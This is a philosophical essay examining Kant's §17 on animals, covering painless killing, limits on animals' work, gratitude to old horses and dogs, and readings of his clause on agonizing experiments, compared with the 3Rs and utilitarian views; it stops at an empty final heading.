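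Even if every step of Egonsson's argument works, it only counts against cruelty in farming, not against killing. Fieldhouse notes that he says nothing against raising animals humanely and killing them painlessly. She thinks his argument would still lead most people towards vegetarianism, since little of the meat on sale meets that standard. Her conclusion is fair, but it would not apply to anyone who could buy from a farm that did meet it.

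Kant's remark about butchers could fill this gap. If killing for a living hardens people even when each death is painless, then everyone who regularly buys meat, even from the best farms, pays somebody to put his own shared feeling at risk. Whether that is wrong depends on what people owe to other people's characters, and Kant mostly denies that they owe anything. He thinks nobody can have a duty to perfect somebody else, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty (6:386). He does add that people should not tempt others into things that will later trouble their consciences (6:394), and a customer whose money keeps a reluctant man on the killing line may be doing that. But this is at least as much a reason to reform the job, for instance by rotating the workers, as a reason to stop eating meat. A patient who pays a surgeon is in a similar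 position, although he has a better excuse.

One could reply that the eater witnesses no killing. Shared feeling is a response to suffering that people see, hear or vividly imagine, and a shopper looking at a packet of sausages has no such suffering to respond to. Egonsson's argument therefore depends on the psychological claim that merely accepting cruelty dulls the feelings of someone who is nowhere near it. This is plausible for a man who knows how the pigs lived and has taught himself not to think about it at dinner, because he practises being unmoved, but much less plausible for a child who has not yet connected sausages with pigs. The reply is even stronger if the killing was painless, because an eater who watched it would still see no suffering to ignore. His case, like the butcher's, would then depend on whether the sight of death hardens people.

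Lara Denis, who has reconstructed Kant's conception of duties regarding animals, has a more limited aim. Cholbi reports that she, like Egonsson, thinks Kant's position would condemn modern factory farming. Kant's permission to kill covers only the killing, and a quick death does not excuse months of confinement beforehand. His rule against cruelty applies to those months and directly to the people who run the farms and work in them, so the case against factory farming needs no argument about people who eat meat or about death. (Suffering that nobody sees is a separate difficulty for him.) Denis's conclusion therefore has firmer support in §17 than Egonsson's, but it does not change the permission to kill.

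### Whether death is a loss to the animal

Kant can say, consistently with the rest of his philosophy, that an animal loses something when it dies. Cholbi observes that Kant regards animals as sentient creatures with interests, whose lives can go well or badly by the standards of their kind. A healthy young hare loses good years of life if a fox or a hunter kills it.

Death can deprive a hare of a summer even if the hare had no plans for it. Kant might have tried to deny this by arguing that animals are not self-conscious and so have no plans for death to frustrate. But he used their lack of self-consciousness for a different purpose, to explain why animals exist merely as means. He told his students that we can sensibly ask why animals exist, but not why human beings do. His answer was that animals exist for human beings, which implies that a lamb killed for food has not missed its purpose.

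Kant's theory of value doesn't count what an animal loses by dying either. Korsgaard's *On the Value of People and Animals* begins with his distinction between price and dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a being with dignity cannot. On this account, a farmer who kills one hen and buys another just like it has lost nothing that matters. The dead hen has lost everything it had, but its loss doesn't count because price measures what things are worth to persons. Korsgaard rejects even "humane" farming, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures*, and Müller has his own Kantian argument against eating animals. Both have to change this part of Kant's theory before they can object to a painless death.

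Kant came closest to counting what an animal loses in a painless death with his idea of shared feeling, since people can share joy as well as pain. A shepherd who enjoys watching his lambs play has a reason to regret killing them, however gently, because their play stops. If the duty to preserve shared feeling extends to shared joy, he should not become a man who can end that play without regret. Kant mentions only suffering in §17 and never extended the duty to joy. Even if he had, the duty would have protected the shepherd's capacity for joy rather than the lambs, so the shepherd could have fulfilled it by feeling sorry and killing them anyway.

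## Work within an animal's strength, and what is due afterwards

Kant permits work in the same clause of §17 that permits killing. People may make animals work if they do not strain them *über Vermögen*, beyond their capacity. He adds in brackets that human beings too have to put up with work of this kind. As with killing, he doesn't ask what the work is for, so a horse may be used for farming or for its owner's leisure.

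Kant gives no separate reason for limiting work to what an animal's strength allows. Müller counts overwork as a breach of the same duty to oneself that cruelty breaches. This is surely right, because a driver who forces an exhausted horse up a hill has to ignore the exhaustion he sees.

### What the comparison with human labour adds

The words in brackets might set a limit, so that nobody may demand more of an animal than people have to endure. Or Kant might only be remarking that people and animals alike have to work hard, and that a horse is no worse off in this respect than a porter.

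Because an ox can pull far more than any man, a ceiling would have to be relative to strength, so that nobody may push an animal closer to its limits than people come to theirs. How much this protects animals depends on which people we compare them with. Many Prussian peasants in 1797 still owed their lords compulsory labour, and a ceiling based on what they endured would allow a great deal. Kant thought that people should not have to endure so much. In the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that a person can hire himself out only for work of a definite kind and amount (6:330). A master who could use a servant's powers as he pleased might work him to death, and the servant would in effect have made himself the master's property. But this argument rests on the servant's freedom, so it can't protect a horse, which Kant thinks people may own.

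Kant's comparison of animals' work with people's reads more like a remark than a limit. In the German text that Schepelmann and Schönecker present, he writes of what people *müssen* ("have to") put up with, not what others may fairly ask of them. He has also just set a limit, the animal's own capacity, and doesn't need a second. He was probably answering a reader who thought it harsh to make animals work at all. The comparison may still help a driver judge when to stop, since anyone who has carried sacks all day knows how tiring the last hour is.

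The remark doesn't fully answer that reader, though. Kant later lets each person choose between a craft, commerce and scholarship, according to the life he would like and the powers it requires. He adds that being a useful member of the world is a duty to oneself (6:445–446). A porter may have had little choice, but he can at least take pride in earning his living. A horse exerts itself as the porter does, but its work has none of the things that, for Kant, give human work its worth.

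### Where the limit begins to apply

Suppose a healthy cart horse can pull one ton along a flat road for eight hours a day, with a rest at noon and every Sunday off. Its owner then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect on the horse | Verdict under the limit on work |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is as fit in autumn as in spring | Allowed |
| Two tons instead of one | It slips and strains, and the driver whips it on | Forbidden from the start |
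| Fourteen hours instead of eight | It manages the morning easily but can hardly stand by night | Forbidden once it is exhausted |
| No rest on Sundays | Each day looks normal, but it is lame by autumn | Unclear |
| Half the load, but a stall too narrow to turn round in | Its work is easy, and it stands still the rest of the time | Allowed |

Kant doesn't say whether an animal's capacity is what it can do today or what it can keep up, so it is unclear whether he would allow working a horse without Sundays off. His concern for shared feeling only partly settles this. The driver will eventually notice the horse limping and have to harden himself to drive on, but by then the damage is done. An owner who has already lamed two horses this way knows that he is likely to lame a third. It makes more sense to measure capacity by what the horse can keep up.

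Animals also differ in how much work they can do, and this changes with age. A load that suits a horse at eight may be too much for it at twenty, so its owner has to give it less work each year and eventually none.

The narrow stall passes because the limit covers only effort. Kant does not ask whether people may own the horse, confine it, choose when it breeds, take away its foal, or make it work without its consent and for no pay beyond its feed. Some of these practices can be cruel, and then his rule against cruelty applies to them. A stall that leaves the horse visibly distressed is an obvious case. But ownership and the lack of consent need not cause any suffering, and Kant thinks a horse has no rational will for anyone to consult. (Müller argues that Kantians should reject the use of animals altogether, but he has to revise Kant's account of duty to do so.)

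### Milking a cow

Many animals serve people in less visible ways than hauling. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, defends Kant's position by applying it to a dairy cow. She argues that two duties to human beings are enough to oblige a farmer to look after the cow. His duty to perfect himself morally forbids him to ignore the cow's distress. His duty to promote other people's happiness gives him a further reason to keep the cow well, since they drink the milk.

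Wilson regards milking as a kind of work. She cites a farmer who thinks of it as a contract in which he cares for his cows and they produce milk, and she notes that cows will walk to a milking robot of their own accord for a treat. The cows' behaviour is good evidence that milking need not be unpleasant, but it doesn't show that there is a contract, because a cow can't consider the terms and reject them.

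Wilson also asks whether a farmer may bring a cow into existence without its consent. She answers that Kant lets parents do this to a child, provided they accept responsibility for its welfare. The comparison gives more support to the farmer's duty to care for the cow than to his freedom to use it. Parents, as she acknowledges, bring up a child to be free, and the farmer has no such plan for the cow.

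Kant's limit on effort hardly applies to the few minutes a cow spends in the milking parlour. The greater strain comes from bearing calves and producing large amounts of milk. If an animal's capacity includes what its body can sustain over time, then a farmer who breeds and feeds cows for yields that wear them out is overworking them, even if they spend most of the day lying down. This goes beyond anything Kant wrote, but it applies the same standard to cows as to the horse given no Sundays off.

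Wilson relies instead on the connection between a cow's comfort and its milk yield. A cow has to release the hormone oxytocin to let down its milk, and stress interferes with this, so farmers have reason to provide sand to lie on, rubber matting and the company of other cows. But a lame cow can still give milk, and a treatment may cost more than the extra milk is worth. Wilson also mentions that dairy cooperatives refuse milk from cows on antibiotics. This protects the people who drink the milk, but it might tempt a farmer to delay treating a sick cow. When the interests of cows and customers conflict like this, only the farmer's duty to himself still protects the cow.

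Critics of dairy farming often object to farmers taking calves from their mothers soon after birth. Wilson thinks these critics are projecting human emotions onto cattle. She cites research to argue that neither cow nor calf suffers much if the farmer separates them at once, before they have bonded, but that separation after months of nursing causes serious distress. Early separation also prevents the cow from crushing the calf, and lets the farmer make sure the calf gets colostrum, the first milk, within two hours. If she is right about the facts, Kant's rules give no reason to object to early separation, because even if a cow loses something by never raising a calf, it doesn't feel the loss.

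### Gratitude to an old horse or dog

Kant's second limit applies when the work is over. In §17 he counts even gratitude to an old horse or dog, "just as if they were members of the household", among a person's duties to himself. He told students in his lectures that a dog's long and faithful service deserves a reward, by analogy with human service, and that its master ought to keep it until it dies, even when it is too old to serve. A master who turns out an old ass or dog because it can't earn its keep shows "a small mind". A man who shoots his dog because it is no longer useful breaches no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but the act is inhuman and damages the humanity in himself that he has a duty to show towards other people.

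It is odd to speak of gratitude for an animal's work, because later in the *Doctrine of Virtue* Kant describes gratitude as honouring a person for a benefit they have done us (6:454). A horse is not a person, and it pulled the cart because someone harnessed it, not because it meant to benefit anyone. Kant seems aware of the difficulty, since he writes "even gratitude" and "just as if". His answer depends on the resemblance between what animals do and what people do. A man who casts off his watchdog after ten years has to override much the same feeling that ought to stop him from casting off an old servant. He can scrap an old cart without overriding that feeling, because nothing the cart did resembles serving.

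Kant also admired a Greek fable about an ass and a "bell of ingratitude". In the usual version, a town puts up a bell for people with complaints, a cast-off animal pulls the rope by accident, and the judges order its owner to feed it. The story is slightly awkward for Kant to praise, because the judges treat the animal as if it had a complaint of its own, whereas he thinks the owner has failed only himself.

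Gratitude requires more of an owner than shared feeling does. He has to provide food and shelter, perhaps for years, with nothing in return. As Müller reads Kant, people should act on their feelings of gratitude towards animals so that their capacity for gratitude grows.

Kant compares animals to "members of the household", in German *Hausgenossen*. Müller points out that the word also referred to the lowest class of farm labourers, who owned no house, land or livestock and could not use the village common. The other villagers had almost no duties towards them. He concludes that the comparison is less heart-warming than it looks, and only confirms that the duty is not owed to the animal.

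This is a useful warning, but Müller's source for the social history is an article about a village in Franconia in the early 1600s. Kant was writing in East Prussia almost two centuries later, and the word had several meanings. He may have meant everyone who lived under one roof. His account of the household in the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* covers husband and wife, children and servants. The comparison still has force on Müller's reading, because Kant held that people have duties to every human being, however little a village thought it owed its poorest labourers. A labourer who had worked faithfully for thirty years would have had a good claim to his employer's gratitude. The two readings differ mainly in whether they suggest a place in the family or a bare living for the old horse.

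### Gratitude and the permission to kill

Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and without torment, yet he condemns a man who shoots his old dog, even if the dog dies at once. These verdicts are consistent because Kant permits killing only where no duty forbids it, and in this case the duty of gratitude for the dog's service does.

On this account, killing the dog is wrong because of the man's reason for doing it, not because of the dog's pain. In the Cambridge translation of the Collins notes, which Wilson quotes, the man "has his dog shot", so he may not be present. He damages himself by treating ten years of service as worth nothing once it stops. Someone who shoots an old dog to end an incurable illness does not dismiss its service in this way, and may be acting out of gratitude. Taken literally, Kant's advice to keep the dog until it dies would forbid that too, but he was talking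 about dogs that are no longer useful, not dogs in agony.

The reconciliation depends heavily on the lectures. In §17 Kant mentions gratitude but does not say that an owner must keep the animal until it dies. Going by the book alone, an owner might give his old horse one last comfortable summer, have it killed painlessly, and believe he had been grateful enough. The lecture notes count against this, but they have less authority than the book. They also don't cover the case of a poor man who can't afford to feed both an old horse and its young replacement. If his children would go hungry, his duty to them must come first, but Kant does not say how much expense he has to bear if they wouldn't.

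Kant also leaves unclear which animals have earned gratitude. His examples are the horse, the dog and the ass, which his neighbours did not usually eat. Farmers commonly worked an ox for years and then fattened it for slaughter. The ox had pulled the plough as faithfully as any horse, so gratitude should have protected it too. Yet Kant permits killing animals without mentioning an exception for those that have worked.

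Wilson's cow raises the same problem. She describes farmers who send a cow to slaughter when it gives less than sixty pounds of milk a day, and admits that one might expect Kant to want it put out to pasture instead. She defends the slaughter on the grounds that the cow exists only because the farmer bred it, it probably cannot foresee the life it will miss, its meat feeds people, and an unprofitable herd could drive the farmer into poverty, which Kant regards as a temptation to vice. The risk of poverty is a serious reason. The other grounds support the general permission to kill, but they do not answer the point about gratitude, because a dog's master may also have bred it, and a dog probably can't foresee its future either. Wilson cites the lecture passage about the dog in support of slaughter, but although Kant denies any duty to the animal there, he also condemns killing it because it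 no longer earns its keep, which is the reason her farmer has for killing the cow.

She could reply that giving milk is not service, because the cow does nothing faithful or deliberate. But a plough horse doesn't deliberately help anyone either, and a family in Kant's day would hardly have said that their wet nurse had done nothing for them.

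## Painful experiments and the requirement of a purpose

Kant lets people kill animals and put them to work whatever their reasons, but he does consider the purpose of experiments. In §17 he condemns agonizing experiments done for mere speculation when their end could be reached without them, while in his lectures he said that experimenters with a good aim can justify their cruelty. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Beispiele für geschlossene/halboffene Aufgaben*, a set of exercises for German schools, prints §17 with a question about whether Kant opposes animal experiments in principle or only with restrictions. "Only with restrictions" is clearly the right answer, but the restrictions are much harder to identify.

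### The wording of the clause

Kant's clause is about *martervolle physische Versuche* (agonizing physical experiments), where *physisch* refers to natural science. *Marter* means torture, so *martervoll* is at least as strong as *Qual*, the torment that he rules out in killing. Weighing a mouse or timing it in a maze does not torture it, so the clause doesn't apply to such experiments.

The experiments Kant has in mind are done *zum bloßen Behufe der Spekulation*, "for the mere purpose of speculation". In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he sometimes uses "speculative" only for claims about things that nobody could ever experience, such as God. No experiment on a dog would help with questions about such things, so here he must mean inquiry that aims only at theoretical knowledge. A physiologist who studies digestion in order to treat ulcers has a further aim, so her work is not *mere*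 speculation.

The next part, *wenn auch ohne sie der Zweck erreicht werden könnte*, is the difficult one. Taken together, *wenn auch* usually means "even if". Kant would then be condemning these experiments even if there were another way to reach their end. But "even if" should introduce something in an experiment's favour, and the existence of another way counts against it. So *wenn* must mean "if", and *auch* must go with *ohne sie*, which gives "if the end could be reached even without them".

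Kant puts commas on both sides of these words, but German requires them around any subordinate clause, so we can't tell from the commas whether he is limiting which experiments he condemns or commenting on all of them.

### Three ways to read it

The most natural reading is that Kant condemns an agonizing experiment only if it both serves mere speculation and has an end that could be reached another way. Müller reads the clause this way. The result is awkward, because an experimenter could then torture a dog out of pure curiosity as long as nothing else would satisfy that curiosity.

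On a second reading, either feature is enough. Kant would condemn every agonizing experiment done for mere speculation, and every one that people could do without, however useful its result. The grammar gives this reading little support, since Kant doesn't write "or" and seems to describe one kind of experiment. Yet several writers who summarize his position end up close to it. Camenzind gives him two conditions for a permissible experiment, an important benefit for science or society and as little harm to the animals as possible. DRZE's *Animal Experiments in Research* (2024), an overview from a German reference centre for bioethics, infers from Kant's view that experiments need a clear goal and must not cause unnecessary harm. If an experiment must meet two conditions, failing either rules it out. The two summaries differ about theoretical research. Camenzind counts a benefit to science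 as a good enough purpose, whereas DRZE thinks one could use Kant's view to argue against basic research, especially if the animals suffer greatly.

Finally, Kant may have meant the second feature to explain what is wrong with the first. On this reading, he assumes that theoretical questions never require torture, because a patient investigator can answer them by observing healthy animals or dissecting dead ones. The clause then condemns all agonizing experiments for mere speculation but doesn't cover useful ones. This reading also makes Kant's word choice odd, since he would more naturally have written *weil* ("because") than *wenn*, and *könnte* ("could") suggests a condition that an experiment may or may not meet.

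The first reading fits the sentence best. But Kant's general rule against cruelty still applies to whatever the clause leaves out. If a technician drips acid into a rabbit's eye to learn something he could have learned from a dish of cells, he makes the rabbit suffer for nothing. He has to ignore its pain, just as a man who beats a dog does, and the usefulness of the information hardly excuses him. So Kant's position as a whole is stricter than this clause, and in practice it comes close to the second reading.

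### Four experiments

The three readings agree on some experiments and differ on others. "Not condemned" in the table means only that the clause does not condemn the experiment, though the rule against cruelty still may.

| Experiment (all of them agonizing) | Both features needed | Either feature enough | Second feature explains the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating a known result | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
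| Basic research with no alternative | Not condemned | Condemned | Condemned, but Kant's reason fails |
| A useful test with a substitute available | Not condemned | Condemned | Not condemned |
| The insulin experiments on dogs | Not condemned | Not condemned | Not condemned |

In Kant's day, travelling lecturers would put a bird in a glass vessel and pump out the air to show that the bird could not live without it. The audience could have learned this from a book, or from watching a bladder swell in the same vessel while the lecturer explained what would happen to a bird. Nobody needed the result for anything. Kant was probably thinking of shows like this, since they have both features he mentions. The verdict would be less clear if a surgeon were teaching students an operation they would soon perform on patients, because his purpose would be practical.

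Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know how a monkey's brain guides its hand, and can find out only by an experiment that causes the monkey severe pain. This could really happen, since according to DRZE, several researchers consider primates irreplaceable in basic neurobiology at present. The first reading permits the experiment, and the second forbids it. On the third, Kant would condemn it because he assumed that there is always another way, and in this case that assumption would be false. A defender could keep the prohibition and look for a better reason for it, or follow Kant's reason and allow an exception.

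The scientist will probably deny that her work is mere speculation, since basic research often leads to treatments that nobody foresaw. Kitcher (2015), in *Experimental Animals*, agrees that one can defend basic research by its track record. But he adds that nobody has systematically reviewed which kinds of experiment produced which benefits, so the defence remains impressionistic. If a vague hope of future benefit is enough, almost no experiment counts as mere speculation, and Kant's restriction excludes hardly anything. If the scientist has to name the disease she hopes to treat, it excludes a great deal. Of the roughly 2.4 million vertebrates, squid and octopuses that German scientists used in 2022, DRZE reports, 55 per cent went into basic biological research. (Most of that research was presumably far from agonizing, and Kant's clause would not apply to it.)

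A company might want to know whether a new cleaning product burns the eyes, and be able to test it on either rabbits or cultured cells that give an equally reliable answer. The rabbit test would protect people, so it isn't mere speculation, and two of the three readings of Kant's clause don't cover it. Kant would still have to condemn it as cruelty, for the reason given above. It is unclear what he would say if the cells cost ten times as much, because he writes that the end *could* be reached another way but does not say how much trouble or expense people should accept to spare an animal.

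Kitcher describes how, in the summer of 1921, two young Canadian researchers, Frederick Banting and Charles Best, found a treatment for what we now call type 1 diabetes. Until then, a child with the disease could hope to live about a year after diagnosis. Banting and Best isolated insulin and used it to keep a dog without a pancreas alive for ten weeks. At least ten more dogs died in later experiments from the diabetes the researchers had given them. By 1923 doctors in many countries could prescribe insulin, and it has since saved millions of lives, including those of some animals.

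These experiments don't violate the clause on any reading. Banting and Best wanted to treat a fatal disease, and in 1921 the only obvious way to find out whether an extract would keep a diabetic body alive was to try it on an animal or a patient. They first harvested insulin in quantity from cattle, which Kant's rules allow if the cattle died quickly. Kitcher calls the case very special because most experiments can't produce such large benefits using so few animals.

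The insulin case is also special because we know the experiments succeeded. Banting and Best did not know in the summer of 1921 that the extract would work. On Kant's view the outcome shouldn't matter, since he judges experimenters by what they are trying to do. If another pair of researchers had killed just as many dogs, with equally good reason to expect a treatment, and found nothing, their experiments would have been no worse than Banting and Best's.

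### Cruelty that has a good aim

In Louis Infield's English translation of Kant's lectures, Kant says that vivisectionists, who experiment on living animals as Banting and Best did, "certainly act cruelly, although their aim is praiseworthy". He thinks they can justify their cruelty because animals "must be regarded as man's instruments", but that nobody can justify it for sport.

Peter Heath's translation of the Collins notes, which Camenzind quotes, has "employed for a good purpose" where Infield has the praiseworthy aim. The difference could matter if an anatomist who cares only about becoming famous cuts open living dogs to develop an operation that will save many patients. He employs his cruelty for a good purpose, but we might hesitate to call his aim praiseworthy. Heath also writes "in sport" for the German *als ein Spiel*, literally "as a game". "Sport" may make an English reader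 think of hunting, whereas *Spiel* suggests any cruelty done for fun. Not every difference is due to the translators, because Infield translated an edition based mainly on the notes of a student called Brauer, and Heath translated Collins's.

Kant's reason here, that animals are our instruments, can't be the whole justification. A bull in a bullring is also an instrument, for entertaining a crowd, yet Kant says that cruelty for sport cannot be justified. He probably also needs the claim that the vivisectionist's aim is good. The vivisectionist does not wrong the dog, because animals are instruments, but one can still object to what his cruelty does to him and to the people he deals with. His good aim gives him an answer to that objection.

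This answer may not be good enough. Baranzke stresses that the ban on cruelty is a *perfect* duty to oneself, and Kant explains in the *Groundwork* (4:421) that a perfect duty allows no exception to suit what someone happens to want. If vivisectionists really are cruel, they seem to break this duty, and it is hard to see how Kant could call that justified.

One solution is to distinguish two meanings of "cruel". The word can describe anyone who knowingly causes great pain, or only someone who enjoys the pain or doesn't care about it. Müller takes the second sense to be the strict one. He argues that people who harm animals for some ordinary purpose, and regret it, need not be cruel or even be making themselves insensitive. If Kant bans only this second kind of cruelty, a vivisectionist who hates hurting his dogs does not break the ban.

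This solution fits the contrast with sport very well, but it doesn't fit Kant's reason for forbidding cruelty, which is that cruelty dulls shared feeling. A good aim doesn't obviously prevent that. The doctors in his remark about English juries had as good an aim as anybody, yet they were hardened. Vivisectionists are probably at greater risk than doctors. A surgeon hurts a patient for the patient's sake, so his sympathy gives him a reason to continue, whereas a vivisectionist's sympathy for the dog gives him a reason to stop, which he has to overrule every time.

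Another solution relies on Kant's claim in the general introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224) that duties cannot conflict. Only their *grounds* can, and then the stronger ground prevails. A vivisectionist has a ground for sparing the dog, because he would damage himself by hurting it, and a ground for experimenting, because he can help the sick. If the second ground is stronger, he has no duty to spare the dog in this case, even though the damage to himself still counts against hurting it.

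This works only if a duty to help others can outweigh a perfect duty to oneself. Müller sees no obstacle, because in his view whether a duty is perfect has no bearing on how important it is. He thinks that whenever cultivating our sympathy would reduce another person's happiness, Kant cannot put our sympathy first. But his argument is about cultivating sympathy, not damaging it. If I skip a visit to a sick friend to help someone else, I can still cultivate my sympathy by going tomorrow, but someone who has tortured animals for years may not get his sympathy back.

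Elsewhere, Kant is reluctant to let people injure themselves for the benefit of others. He says that giving away a tooth to be implanted in someone else's mouth is partial suicide (6:423). On the same page, he asks whether a man who leaps to certain death to save his country has murdered himself, and he leaves the question open. So he thinks a benefit to others is sometimes relevant, but certainly not always enough to justify injuring oneself.

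The lectures, where the duty is to humanity or to other people, may be easier to defend on this point than the book. If cruelty is wrong because it makes people treat others worse, then a cure that helps others enough can make up for that risk. In §17 the duty is to oneself, and a cure for diabetes does not repair the experimenter's own character. Kant may have kept the old verdict, or the hint of it in §17, without noticing that his new argument supported it less well.

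Camenzind draws a much stricter conclusion, summarizing an argument he published in 2018 against Kant's own view in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. He argues that agonizing experiments violate people's perfect duty to themselves as moral beings, so people should condemn them even if they serve a morally required purpose. This would rule out the experiment with the bird in the glass vessel and, if a dog's slow death from diabetes counts as agony, the insulin experiments too.

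Camenzind takes the 1797 rule more seriously than Kant did. The argument also creates a problem for Kant's defenders, who often cite the perfect duty as evidence that Kant protects animals strictly. It is hard to explain why such a strict duty would give way to medicine, and if it does, it is less strict than they suggest.

A defender's best reply is that an experiment violates the duty only if it damages the experimenter, or at least tends to. Kitcher mentions well-known photographs of Banting and Best with their dogs, and sees no reason to doubt that the two men were fond of them. If they hurt the dogs no more than they had to, and still minded doing it, they may have kept the feeling that Kant wanted people to protect. This is possible after a few experiments on a few dogs, but much less likely after a whole career of experiments that cause severe pain. Camenzind's conclusion is therefore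 too general if it rests on the damage to shared feeling, and Kant's permission is too general if it requires only a good aim.

### Kant and modern rules for experiments

In 1959, the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for animal experiments, now called the 3Rs. As Camenzind explains them, an experiment on animals is permissible only if no method without animals exists (replacement), it uses no more animals than necessary (reduction), and it causes them as little harm as possible (refinement). He thinks Kant agrees with these principles.

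Kant agrees most clearly with *replacement*, because he mentions experiments whose end people could reach another way. On the strictest reading of his sentence, however, he applies this only to experiments done for speculation, while Russell and Burch apply it to every experiment.

*Refinement* fits well with Kant's attention to torment, since an experimenter who can use an anaesthetic and doesn't bother to is causing pain for no reason. But Kant's clause doesn't cover experiments in which anaesthesia prevents the pain. If a student anaesthetises a rat, opens it up to satisfy his curiosity and kills it before it wakes, he has only killed it without torment, and Kant allows that without requiring a purpose.

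Kant says nothing that corresponds to *reduction*. If a test needs 20 mice and a careless researcher uses 200, the other 180 suffer for nothing, and the rule against cruelty applies. If she kills the extra mice painlessly, Kant has no clear objection. According to DRZE, German laboratories killed almost 712,000 animals for scientific purposes in 2022 without first experimenting on them. Russell and Burch would expect a laboratory to ask whether it needed that many, whereas Kant would require only that it kill them quickly and without torment.

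Many European regulations also require a *harm–benefit analysis*, in which a committee or an official weighs the harm an experiment will do to the animals against its expected benefit. Camenzind points out that Kant does not require this. Suppose researchers could make a common cold one day shorter, but only by causing thousands of monkeys severe pain for months. Their aim is useful, and they give the monkeys as much pain relief as the experiment allows. The experiment would almost certainly fail a harm–benefit analysis. Kant has no such test, because he does not weigh the monkeys' suffering against the benefit.

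Kant could reach the same verdict only by a different argument. The worse the pain, the more the researchers have to harden themselves to cause it, so perhaps they need a better reason. That would give him a kind of proportionality, but one based on the danger to the researchers. He could then allow one experiment and forbid another that hurt the monkeys just as much, because the second team was more easily hardened.

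Some of Kant's defenders compare him favourably with modern animal ethics. Camenzind reports that Federica Basaglia finds Kant's position on experiments about as strong as that of Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. Altman claims that Kant's verdicts on experiments are also compatible with animal rights, and adds that for Kant "human interests do not automatically trump animal interests". Camenzind rejects both comparisons. Singer would forbid even an experiment with a good purpose if the harm outweighed the benefit. Regan's theory of animal rights would end all invasive experiments, including tests that make medicines safer. In Kant's theory, animal interests can't be weighed against human interests, because he does not count them morally.

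Camenzind is right about Altman's claim and about Basaglia overlooking the missing step in Kant's position, but her comparison still has some merit. As DRZE notes, Singer does not want an absolute ban on animal experiments, so he and Kant could both accept the insulin experiments. In some cases Kant might even be stricter. Suppose a single agonizing experiment on one dog would answer a question about the origin of life and delight millions of curious people. A utilitarian might decide that so much enjoyment outweighed the dog's pain. If a merely speculative purpose is enough to condemn an experiment, Kant would condemn this one no matter how many people wanted to know the answer.

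Harm–benefit analysis is also less exact than it sounds. Kitcher thinks that even people who support basic research should admit they are unable to weigh its expected benefits against the animals' suffering. This doesn't make the analysis pointless, because the monkeys with the colds are an easy case. But it does mean that in much of basic research Kant's lack of a weighing step matters less than one might expect, since nobody can do the weighing properly anyway. (Korsgaard avoids the weighing for a different reason. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, she argues from a Kantian starting point that painful, invasive or fatal medical experiments on animals are simply wrong.)

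### When another way becomes available

Kant's condition about alternatives rules out more experiments as science advances. An experiment that was the only way to learn something in 1921 may have a substitute today, in which case it is no longer excused. DRZE lists substitutes such as cell cultures, computer simulations that predict how a substance will act on the body, and organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from cells. It expects such methods to replace animal safety tests completely in cosmetics research. In drug research, scientists say they still need whole animals, because a culture of liver cells won't show what a drug does to the heart.

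This also makes the condition depend on how the end is described. DRZE mentions European rules that require companies to test substances on animals before people come into contact with them. Suppose a company has a method using human cells that predicts side effects as well as a painful test on dogs, but the regulator hasn't accepted it yet. The test on dogs is unnecessary if the company's end is to find out whether the drug is safe, but necessary if its end is to get the drug approved. Kant's rule would be very weak if the second description were enough, since any official could make a painful test necessary just by requiring it. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the regulator too, who could accept the other method and so has no good reason to demand the dogs' suffering.

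Animal experiments must also help achieve their purpose. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, estimated in 2004 that they predict about 70 per cent of a drug's undesirable effects on humans. By contrast, DRZE cites cases in which animal experiments led polio researchers to wrong hypotheses and made thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, seem safe. An unreliable test can still be worth doing if nothing better exists. But if researchers learn almost nothing about human patients from it, they cannot defend the animals' pain by saying they have no other way to reach their end, because the animal experiments do not reach it either.

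Kant does not say whether researchers have to look for alternatives or only use the ones they already know about. Researchers who never look can always say they know of no other way. If the duty is to protect one's own sympathy, that is a poor excuse, because someone who minded the animals' pain would want to find out whether it was necessary.

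## How much protection the limits give

Schopenhauer complained that Kant wants people to feel compassion for animals only "for the sake of practice", and many later critics have found Kant's protection of animals far too weak. Several Kant scholars disagree. Müller quotes Oliver Sensen, who calls this protection "quite strong", and Altman, who finds in Kant "many of the most important policies of animal rights and animal welfare philosophies". Patrick Kain, whom Camenzind quotes, says more cautiously that it isn't clear that Kant's theory demands much less regard for animals, at a fundamental level, than many of its rivals do.

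### The case for strong protection

Some of Kant's defenders, including Denis and Barbara Herman, argue that animals need not lose anything if people owe the duties to themselves rather than to the animals, because what a duty requires need not depend on whom a person owes it to. Suppose a groom has to water a horse every two hours on a hot day. He might owe this to the horse's owner, to himself or, if Kant is wrong, to the horse, but the horse gets the same water in each case.

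Kant argues that nobody can set aside a duty to himself at will, because it is a duty to the humanity in his own person (6:417–418). This answers the problem that such duties may seem easy to escape, just as a man who promises himself to give up sugar can let himself off the next day. According to the Collins notes, Kant told his students that duties to oneself "take first rank and are the most important duties of all" (27:341).

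This also gives Kant an answer to an objection from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick asked why harming animals, if it is acceptable in itself, should make someone more likely to harm people if he keeps the difference between the two clearly in mind. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, replies on Kant's behalf that such a person still violates a duty to himself, as the castaway with his goats does.

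Denis adds that Kant asks more of people than utilitarians do, because he recognizes duties regarding insects. Camenzind answers that utilitarians would count insects too if science showed that insects were sentient, and that research since Denis wrote has reopened that question. But he concedes that Kant's rule about gratitude to old horses and dogs goes beyond any current animal welfare law.

Scholars also disagree about what it means that Kant puts §17 among the *perfect* duties to oneself. Baranzke thinks it gives duties regarding animals a "place of honour". Müller replies that not all of these duties are perfect, and that Kant does not let people make exceptions to either perfect or imperfect duties just because they would like to. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, defends indirect duties but agrees with Müller that both kinds are fully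 binding. Kant also gives duties to oneself the "first rank". Müller takes this to mean that someone who doesn't behave as a moral agent at all can't fulfil duties to others either, which doesn't imply that each particular duty to oneself outweighs each duty to other people.

Baranzke is right that the ban on cruelty is strict. Nobody may torment a cat and make up for it by being kind to cats at other times. But a strict rule can still cover very little, so how well Kant protects animals depends mainly on how much of what people do to them falls under his rule.

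### Müller's grid

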